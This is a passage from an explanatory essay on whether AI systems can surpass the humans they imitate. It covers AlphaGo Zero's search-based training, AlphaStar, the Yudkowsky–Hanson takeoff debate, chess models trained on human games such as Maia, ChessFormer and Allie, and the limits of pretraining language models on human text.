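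Suppose only two moves are worth considering, and the network assigns a probability of 70 percent to move A and 30 percent to move B. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.5, because B captures a large group several moves later. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, the sum for A is $0.1 + 0.7 \times 10/81 \approx 0.19$, and for B it is $0.5 + 0.3 \times 10/21 \approx 0.64$, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages don't change, the remaining 1,500 simulations all try B too. B then ends with 1,520 visits to A's 80, a ratio of 19 to 1, even though the network gave A more than twice B's probability.

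### A teacher stronger than its pupil

These visit counts become the lesson. AlphaGo Zero plays games against itself, running a search before every move, and stores three things for each position: the position, the share of visits each move received, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the eventual result, $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

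$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's choices. In the example above, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 5 percent for A and 95 percent for B, so the penalty is $-0.05\ln 0.7 - 0.95\ln 0.3 \approx 1.16$. It would fall to its minimum, 0.20, if the network had given the same percentages. The third term, in which $c$ is only 0.0001, discourages very large parameters, which tend to fit the training positions too closely.

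The second term in AlphaGo Zero's loss function is the same kind of penalty that trains a language model to predict the next word. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns its moves by copying examples, much like a program trained to imitate human games, but its examples come from a search that plays better than the network does on its own.

The search finds better moves than the network alone because it averages many estimates of later positions, where captures have happened and the outcome is clearer, instead of relying on one estimate of the current position. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules give the exact result. Training then enables the network to recognize some of what the search found without searching, so the next search starts from a better network and finds better moves again. The real results of games provide a check, since a search that merely repeated the network's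 mistakes would lead to wrong predictions of who wins.

Silver and colleagues measured the finished network's Elo rating at 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and at 5,185 when it used the kind of search it had been trained to imitate. With a gap that large, the network alone could expect to win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search. Even without search, it was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and needed both search and 176 graphics processors to beat Fan Hui.

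The robotics researcher Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools and explained it in the May 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. The discussion contrasts AlphaGo with reinforcement learning for language models. A language model may write over 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, before receiving a single score, so training must work out which tokens mattered. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, proposes an improvement at every move.

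Self-play alone was not enough to pass the best humans. Silver and colleagues mention two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that improved by playing themselves but reached only a weak amateur level. Both estimated the value of positions, but neither used search to find better moves to copy. So a program without human teachers can also get stuck, even near the bottom of the human range.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. After 19 hours it had learned which groups of stones could survive and how stones influence distant parts of the board. It found corner sequences that professionals use and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was slow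 to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human players learn in their first lessons. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

### Human games compared with self-play

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it also differed from earlier versions in other ways, so its strength alone can't show how much human games matter. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server, and gave it the same kind of search. Its loss function was also the same, except that the network learned to predict the human player's move instead of the search's choices, and predicting the winner had much less weight.

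The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. Its top choice matched the move played in 60.4 percent of positions from KGS games it had not seen. On professional games it scored 54.3 percent, against 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero after three days. It also started out much stronger, since AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

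This experiment separates skill at predicting people from skill at the game more cleanly than any match against a champion. Both players had the same network design and could look ahead, so neither factor explains the difference. However, the KGS games came from amateurs, and a network that learned only from top professionals might have played better. The human games were also a fixed collection, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training games improved as it did.

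The ratings of the successive versions, from a tournament with five seconds per move, are as follows.

| Program | Elo rating | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No |
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 | No |

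AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's. By the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of 99.98 percent, or about one loss in 4,100 games. The version with that rating used a larger network, which trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. A smaller version, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That score would be rare if the true chance of winning each game were below 97 percent, so the match alone supports a lead of at least 600 points. The larger version also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 percent that their ratings predict.

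Programs that mostly play related programs can end up with inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to connect the scale to human play. Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo Lee, which would put him about 240 points below it, or near 3,500, though five games are too few for a precise estimate. On that rough estimate, AlphaGo Zero finished some 1,700 points above one of the best human players. Its rating rose smoothly during training, without pausing at the human level.

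### The years of research and the hours of training

In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, again started from random play and received only the rules. According to Silver and colleagues, it passed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after 8. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 900 times as many.

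Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, because people had to invent good methods and build fast computers. AlphaZero crossed it within four hours by running a finished method on a large amount of hardware. It had 5,000 of Google's specialized chips producing practice games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

A forecast about human-level AI should also include the time between the first system that matches skilled people and the first that clearly surpasses all of them. In Go, after decades in which programs were weaker than professionals, this took 15 months, and engineers kept improving the programs throughout. AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015, and in January 2017 AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won them all.

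### Programs that began by copying people

AlphaGo Master shows that a program can start by learning from human games and still far surpass human players. It had the same network design, search and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept some hand-written features and learned to imitate human moves before improving through self-play. Its Elo rating was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Human data may have held it back slightly, but the programs' other differences could also explain the gap.

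Human data was nearly necessary in StarCraft II. Two players build economies and armies in real time, each sees only part of the map, and a program can choose among about $10^{26}$ actions at every step. It must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) argues that a program without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding a good strategy. A beginner who builds aircraft and uses them badly will lose more often than one who sticks to ground troops, so trial and error steers the program away from aircraft before it learns to use them well.

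In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 percent, then refined it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. After that, AlphaStar improved in a league of programs that played each other. Plain self-play can go in circles, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent this, the league included some programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones, and the main ones also had to keep beating their own past versions. AlphaStar was penalized throughout for straying too far from human play.

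DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages against people on the game's official server, under anonymous accounts.

| Stage | Rating | Place among ranked human players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 on average | top 16 percent |
| After 27 days in the league | not given here | top 0.5 percent |
| After 44 days in the league | 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the race played | top 0.15 percent |

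After learning only by imitation, AlphaStar was still about 2,500 rating points below the players whose wins it had studied last. This is weaker evidence than it appears that imitation limits how strong a system can get, because the developers wanted the imitator to learn a wide range of strategies and did not try to make it as strong as possible. Playing against other programs then raised its rating by more than 2,000 points. A system can therefore need human data to get started and still improve beyond the level it reached by imitation.

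AlphaStar did not clearly pass the best humans. Its rating exceeded 6,200 with only one of the three races a player can choose, Protoss. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues note that their tests did not measure how well it would hold up against opponents who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws. Its level of play also did not reflect strategy alone. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reports complaints from many observers that an earlier version beat professionals through speed and accuracy no human could match. The later version played under stricter limits, which a professional player approved.

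### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived the "AI-foom debate", an argument about takeoff that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had online in late 2008. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an extremely fast rise in a machine's ability. In MIRI's (formerly the Singularity Institute's) *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he gave several reasons for thinking the program favored his position.

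Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view of AI progress. The program discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge of each subject to slow AI down, because a machine would have to acquire it piece by piece. Hanson also expected progress to depend on many specialized parts from many companies, but a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from having no serious chance against professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without improving their own code. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

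Hanson had already answered a similar claim about Go programs on his blog, Overcoming Bias. There he repeated his 1998 view that most gains come from many small improvements, and added that most innovation comes from detailed practice, not targeted research. In 2017 he replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, and that computer science already had others that far exceed people at a narrow task, such as methods for sorting lists. He argued that useful software mostly combines such tools in complicated ways, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. In his view, the dispute had always been about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the whole range of economic work, and a program for one board game could offer little evidence about that.

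Yudkowsky was right about the value of human knowledge in Go, but his point about a single laboratory's lead has held up less well. By 2020 the engineer David Wu had built KataGo, an open-source program that also learned without human games, using about one-fortieth of the computing power that a very strong Go program had previously required. Jang estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

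Hanson said that the complexity of broadly capable systems would be evidence for or against his view. He also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. Language models have since gained abilities in many subjects from fairly simple designs, which counts against him on both points. But their success doesn't show that one system can outgrow everyone else, which was the claim he cared about most.

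In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had gone further in his direction than his own side of the debate had argued. Simple systems had begun to generalize and improved quickly with more computing power, so developers might reach human level or somewhat beyond it without any self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that AI could "hang out" for a while below superintelligence before a foom began, which weakens his older forecast.

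### What makes games easier than other work

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect model of its world because it was given the complete rules of Go, which let its search compute exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. The rules are the most important item in Silver and colleagues' list of what the program knew in advance, which also includes the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing. No such rules exist for treating a patient or running a company. A search that relies on a poor model of the world can prefer a bad plan because the model predicts that it will work. AlphaStar had no search of this kind, partly because hidden information makes the future of a StarCraft game hard to compute.

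The rules of chess and Go also make it possible to check the result of a game automatically, as a proof checker does for a proof in mathematics. In much other work, the result takes years to appear, or people disagree about whether it was good.

Practice was nearly unlimited as well. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because mistakes did no harm and each move took under half a second. Where practice means slow experiments, even a very fast mind has to wait for results, as More objected in 1998. In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that his opponents might now argue that the real world contains facts even a very fast mind could not learn quickly, and he asked them to state this openly as an assumption. The assumption is reasonable for work that depends on slow experiments. Even unlimited practice leaves gaps, and people later beat superhuman Go programs by steering them into kinds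 of positions the programs misjudged.

AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself either. Training changed the numbers in its network, and each better network led to a better search, but the learning method stayed as its makers had written it. In Yudkowsky's 2002 terms, this was weak self-improvement. The human designers made large improvements that AlphaGo Zero had no means of making to itself. When Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points over the one in AlphaGo Lee. Merging the separate networks for moves and values added about 600 more.

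Other AI systems have since begun to do some of that work. Jang set AI agents to run experiments on his own Go program in a continuous loop. The agents could already run experiments and tune settings quite well, but they had trouble choosing what to investigate next and abandoning unproductive lines of research.

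## Chess models trained only to predict human moves

Chess provides a cleaner test of how far copying can go than AlphaStar's imitation stage, which its designers did not build for strength. The website Lichess publishes records of more than a billion games, with the players' ratings, and several research groups have trained networks on them solely to predict a person's next move.

### The Maia networks

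McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia by training AlphaZero's type of network to predict human moves, using human games instead of self-play. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each version learned from 12 million games between players in its band. Maia gives every move in the current position a probability and plays the most probable one, without looking ahead.

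A shortage of games probably doesn't limit Maia. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, can improve from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 with 12 million self-play games, although it also uses search.

On new games, the Maia networks matched the human move in 46 to 53 percent of positions, compared with 33 to 41 percent for Stockfish and at most 46 percent for Leela. No network could come close to 100 percent, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. Each network was most accurate for players near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move 65 percent of the time, so any difference in skill between them comes from the other 35 percent of positions.

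Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia 1100's Lichess account page shows a rating of 1510 for medium-length games, about 400 points above the players it copied.

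The advantage disappears for the stronger networks. A Lichess user, mullerrj, recorded Maia 1900 at 1728 in slow games, below the players it copied. One user's note is weak evidence, and Lichess keeps separate ratings for fast and slow games, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in the bots' public ratings. The weakest Maia networks appear to outperform their players, but the networks' strength rises much less than the players' with each step up in the training band. Maia 1900 seems clearly weaker than an average player in its band except in very fast games.

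That exception suggests that Maia copies people's moves without doing the calculation behind them, and so falls further behind when they think for longer. People with a minute for the whole game play mostly by intuition, but with more time they calculate.

### A proof of the imitation ceiling

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the imitation ceiling. Suppose $k$ experts answer questions, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. In chess, a question is a position and an answer is a move. Each answer earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after the move, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of someone who answers according to $f$. "Transcendence" means that the trained model's average reward is higher than every expert's.

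If each question is equally likely to go to any expert, a model with unlimited data and a perfect fit learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The model's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

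As an example of Proposition 1, suppose three players find the best move 40, 50 and 60 percent of the time. A model that perfectly imitates all three finds it 50 percent of the time, so it does better than the weakest player but worse than the strongest.

The proof assumes that the model samples at a temperature of 1, choosing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Developers can change the temperature with a single setting. The second assumption fails without anyone intending it when people write about what they know.

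### How a vote can beat the voters

A perfect imitator's most probable move is the one that the experts it imitates collectively favor, so lowering the temperature toward zero works like holding a vote among them. By Proposition 2, a model can beat its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if a player who always made the winning move in this vote would beat that expert.

Suppose a position has two plausible moves, and each player independently finds the right one 60 percent of the time. If three players vote, the majority is right when all three are right ($0.6^3 = 0.216$) or exactly two are ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$), which adds up to 65 percent. The majority of five players is right 68 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time, because the majority usually outvotes individual mistakes even though no player has improved.

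The result depends on the mistakes being independent. If all 101 players are right in the same 60 percent of positions and wrong in the rest, the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time. Real players share some mistakes but not others. Suppose one position in five contains a trap that everyone falls into, and in the other positions each player independently finds the right move 75 percent of the time. Each player is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority vote of a large group is right 80 percent of the time and can't do better.

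Chess players share such traps. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the Maia networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A vote among 1100-rated players would choose it too. Even when players make terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that voting helps in two simple cases. Proposition 3 covers a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random. If a player picks the best of 30 moves 60 percent of the time and otherwise moves at random, the best move has a probability of about 61 percent and every other move about 1 percent. At low temperature, the imitator always plays the best move, so a model can transcend even a single person if that person's mistakes are random.

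Proposition 4 covers experts who each know part of a subject and guess elsewhere. For example, ten experts might each know a different tenth of the answers on a test with four choices per question. On any question, one expert is certain and nine guess. The right answer gets $(1 + 9 \times 0.25)/10 = 32.5$ percent of the probability, and each wrong answer gets 22.5 percent. A low-temperature imitator therefore answers everything correctly, while each expert scores only 32.5 percent. This works because the guesses are spread evenly; if the nine all believed the same wrong answer, the imitator would choose it too.

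### The ChessFormer experiment

To test these predictions, Zhang and colleagues trained models called ChessFormer, each with 50 million parameters. ChessFormer works like a small language model. It reads the written record of a game one character at a time and predicts the next one, without being given the board, the rules or player ratings. If it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts, it loses the game.

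One model was trained only on 2023 Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the Lichess ratings of these Stockfish versions from several hundred games against Maia bots.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model with a limit of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model with a limit of 1300 reached about 1500. With a 450-point lead over the best players in its training data, the first model would be expected to score about 93 percent against them. Both models surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the propositions predict. The model with a limit of 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

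Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the weakest model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance from 37.8 to 40.0 percent on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. A weak player can make reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so removing a few blunders can raise the player's rating by hundreds of points.

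ChessFormer clearly beat everyone it had learned from, which disproves the strongest version of the imitation ceiling. But its gain was entirely within the human range. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give the average Lichess rating as 1525, with only 5 percent of players below 1000, so the model trained on the weakest players rose from near the bottom of the Lichess population to roughly the middle.

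Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player with extra mistakes. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't add knowledge that the voters lack.

They checked this by measuring how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The measure, entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. It was highest in the games limited to 1000 and lowest in those limited to 1500, as the explanation requires. But three datasets can show only a rough pattern, and most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames.

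None of the three models got much beyond 1500, but this could also be because a network of this size can't do much better from written moves alone. The Maia networks' ratings favor the diversity account, since their advantage over their players also shrinks as the players get stronger, although size and lack of search could produce that pattern too.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

The players a chess model learns from all do the same task, but people who write about the world know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass the people whose writing it learns from. They tested each with a large network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have learned the answers earlier. The training texts came from simulated experts, each with limited knowledge.

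Skill denoising is the voting effect. Each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. The right answer could win with as few as 20 votes out of 100 because the experts' false beliefs differed, which split the other votes.

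Skill selection lets a model draw on whoever knows the subject. It can work even at temperature 1, because it breaks the condition that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can surpass both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the chance that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, each expert must write more about the subjects they know better than the other expert does.

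Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 50 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70 percent. If the lawyer writes nine in ten legal texts and the doctor writes nine in ten medical texts, a perfect imitator scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86$ percent. If each writes half the texts in both fields, it scores 70 percent. If the original shares are reversed, so that each writes nine in ten texts in the other's field, it scores 54 percent. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

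Skill generalization covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know where a fictional singer was born, and another might know who governs that town. A model must combine the two facts to say who governs the singer's birthplace. Simple shortcuts, such as always naming the most common governor, were right on 20 percent of such questions. A trained model reached 34 percent, or 37 percent when the training texts worded the facts in more varied ways. Accuracy rose above 60 percent when the model wrote down the intermediate step, because each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

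All these results come from an artificial world with clear facts and tidy mistakes. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery". Combining two known facts can produce an answer nobody had, but that is very different from inventing a new method.

Cunningham (2023) earlier proposed five mechanisms in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Three of them, noise, specialization and interpolation, correspond closely to denoising, selection and generalization. The other two are better priors (better starting assumptions about what patterns the world contains) and tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain.

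His example of interpolation uses simple arithmetic. Suppose the world contains three hidden numbers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. One person has observed that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8$ and $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4$, so she can work out that $w_2 = 2$. Another knows the same total and that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6$, so he can work out that $w_3 = 1$. Neither can calculate $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, but a model trained on both people's observations can, because together they imply that $w_1 = 5$ and the answer is 2. The method fails if people also write down guesses about things they haven't observed, since the model then learns a blend of their errors.

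Better priors would help if a set of records contained a pattern that people had missed. A model trained on old astronomical observations might predict the next one from a cycle no astronomer had noticed. It might do so if asked to continue the list of observations, but give an astronomer's answer if asked where Venus will be. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model using a pattern that people had missed.

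Tacit knowledge helps because people often recognize quality better than they can produce it. A reader may recognize a persuasive essay but be unable to write one. If a model learns to predict her judgments, a computer can search through many essays for the one she would rate highest. This requires a step beyond imitation, either search or reinforcement learning.

Cunningham also distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman". Let $a$ be the right answer to a question and $\hat a_i$ the answer given by person $i$ of $n$. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions is 100. Ann answers 100 and 130, and Ben answers 80 and 100. The last column gives the mean squared error that a machine must match or beat.

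| Grade | The machine must do at least as well as | Formula | Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | people on average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(a - \hat a_i)^2]$ | 325 |
| Medium | the average of everyone's answers | $\mathbb{E}[(a - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 162.5 |
| Strong | the best person | $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a - \hat a_i)^2]$ | 200 |
| Super-strong | the best answer anyone gives to each question | $\mathbb{E}[\min_i (a - \hat a_i)^2]$ | 0 |

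In this example, the medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one, but with other answers it could be easier. Cunningham argues that imitation can easily reach the first three grades by reducing noise and combining specialists, but that the super-strong grade requires one of the other mechanisms. Numerical answers are a partial exception, because averaging can produce an answer nobody gave. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, their average is correct though neither guess is. A vote between chess moves can't do this, because it always selects a move that somebody would play.

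| Route | Beats the average person | Beats the best person | Gives answers no person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Yes | Yes, if people's mistakes differ | Only by averaging numbers |
| Drawing on specialists | Yes | Yes, across several subjects | No |
| Combining facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the separate facts are in the data |
| Better priors | Yes | Yes | Possible, but without a clear example in 2023 |
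| Tacit knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, with search or reinforcement learning |

Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance when he wrote, partly because of how researchers test for it. Many tests use human answers as the answer key, so a model that was right where the people were wrong would lose marks. Chess avoids this problem because a better player wins more games, regardless of what people think of the moves.

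### Adding search to an imitation model

Chess players can often recognize a good position without being able to find the moves that lead to it. Maia's networks have a similar ability because they learn to predict who will win as well as the next move. A search can use the predictions of who will win to look for moves that lead to favorable positions.

Jacob and colleagues added the kind of tree search used in AlphaGo Zero to the Maia networks, with only 50 simulations per move. The higher the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, the more closely the search follows the move probabilities learned from human games, so at a high value the program plays much as it would without search. Lowering the constant makes the program rely more on its estimates of who will win, even if they lead to moves few people would play.

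With some settings, search made the program both stronger and more human-like. Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players in its own rating band 53.2 percent of the time without search and 54.3 percent with search at $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$, but only 52.4 percent at $c_{\text{puct}} = 0.5$. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the program also won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search, equivalent to a lead of about 380 rating points. Both versions chose moves at temperature 1, so part of this lead may come from search removing random mistakes, which a lower temperature would also do.

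McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that giving Maia a short search lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search strayed too far from human moves. Jacob and colleagues, by contrast, found that search helped, most of all with predicting strong players, which fits the idea that strong players calculate more. *Matilda* (2026) also guides a search with a model of human moves, Maia-3, a successor to the original Maia networks.

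*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurements against people. It describes Allie, a model with 355 million parameters trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game and how long a person would think. Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives the models' estimated ratings from games against players rated about 2500, who are in the top half percent on the site.

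| Program | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network for the highest band | 2138 |
| Allie, choosing moves in proportion to their probability | 2136 |
| Allie, always choosing the most probable move | 2260 |
| Allie, with 50 search simulations per move | 2318 |
| Allie, with the same average search but more where people think longer | 2528 |

These figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other. The version of Allie that always chose the most probable move was rated 2260 against these strong players but only 1799 against players rated about 1100. A player who beats beginners in nearly every game gets a low estimate, because you can't tell from those wins how much stronger the player is.

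Always choosing the most probable move added 124 points, far less than the roughly 450 points by which the weakest ChessFormer surpassed its best sources. It also left Allie 240 points short of its opponents, even though the researchers had set it to play like someone rated 2500. Allie takes the players' ratings as an input, as does Tang, Jiao and colleagues' *Maia-2* (2024), a single network for all skill levels, but entering an expert's rating evidently does not make such a model play at that level.

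Adding search closed the gap. The best version used predictions of how long a person would think about each position to decide where to search, so it imitated how people spend their thinking time as well as the moves they play. It played as well as its opponents, as the researchers intended, but not as well as the top professionals, whose ratings are near 3000.

Search also adds information that imitating moves does not provide. The program uses the rules of chess to work out which positions can follow, and Allie's estimates of who will win come from the results of real games. These rules and results don't depend on what people believe about chess. Human data can still limit such a program, as it did when AlphaGo Zero overtook a network that used the same kind of search but had learned from human Go games.

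### Imitating a superhuman teacher

Another way to raise the limit on a model's strength is to change who it imitates. DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and used the Stockfish chess engine to score every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the scores, and in play it chose the move with the highest predicted score.

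The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, with no search of its own. That is grandmaster level and far above Allie without search, though the rating scales and opponents differ too much for an exact comparison. It was still trained by supervised copying, without self-play or reward for winning. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned from examples produced by a search, but the search was Stockfish's rather than its own.

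*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design to imitate both human players and the chess engine Leela. It is unrelated to the similarly named models of 2024. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicts 57.1 percent of human moves. Another version was trained on games that Leela played against itself with 600 search steps per move. Without search, this version reached an Elo rating of 2466 in a tournament between programs, while DeepMind's network reached 2299. With that lead, its expected score against DeepMind's network is about 72 percent of the points.

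When networks were trained on a chess engine's games, the engine's strength mattered far more than its design. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained networks on games played by two versions of Leela, one built on an older type of network and one on their own type. The networks trained on each version's games were almost equally strong.

A model can therefore learn skill that no human has by imitation, but only if a system with that skill already exists. In chess, that system was Stockfish, which came from decades of work on search and from millions of self-play games. Most human work has no comparable system to imitate.

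## Language models trained on human text

On most subjects, a language model has no superhuman source to copy, as a chess model has in the chess engine Stockfish, and learns from human writing instead. The first stage of its training, pretraining, is next-word prediction on web pages, books, scientific papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers. The leading chatbots have all had this further training, so the cleanest evidence about prediction alone comes from older base models and from small models that researchers build for a single experiment.

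### The case for a plateau

Text records what people knew or believed when they wrote it. Pretraining rewards a model for matching that text, so a model that corrected a common textbook error would score worse than one that repeated it.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the problem by imagining an AI trained on human reasoning in different eras. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in objects. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to gods, 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics and 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got from each view to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. A system that cannot do this, however sophisticated, becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

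On this argument, pretraining lacks the exploration and the feedback from the world that discovery needs. Exploration means trying something that nobody has tried, and feedback from the world can prove an idea right even if every expert expected it to fail. AlphaGo Zero had both, since it could play any legal move and the rules determined who had won. Pretraining adjusts a model to match a fixed collection of text, so the model has no chance to act and see the result.

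Silver and Sutton add that developers have used most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. They give no figures for either claim.

Another version of the argument is that models can't keep learning the way people do. A physicist who spends a year on a new problem understands it far better by the end. A model can learn to write as she would at the start or the end of that year, but its parameters stop changing when training ends. After that, it can learn only from what is in its prompt, which is a poor substitute for a year of study.

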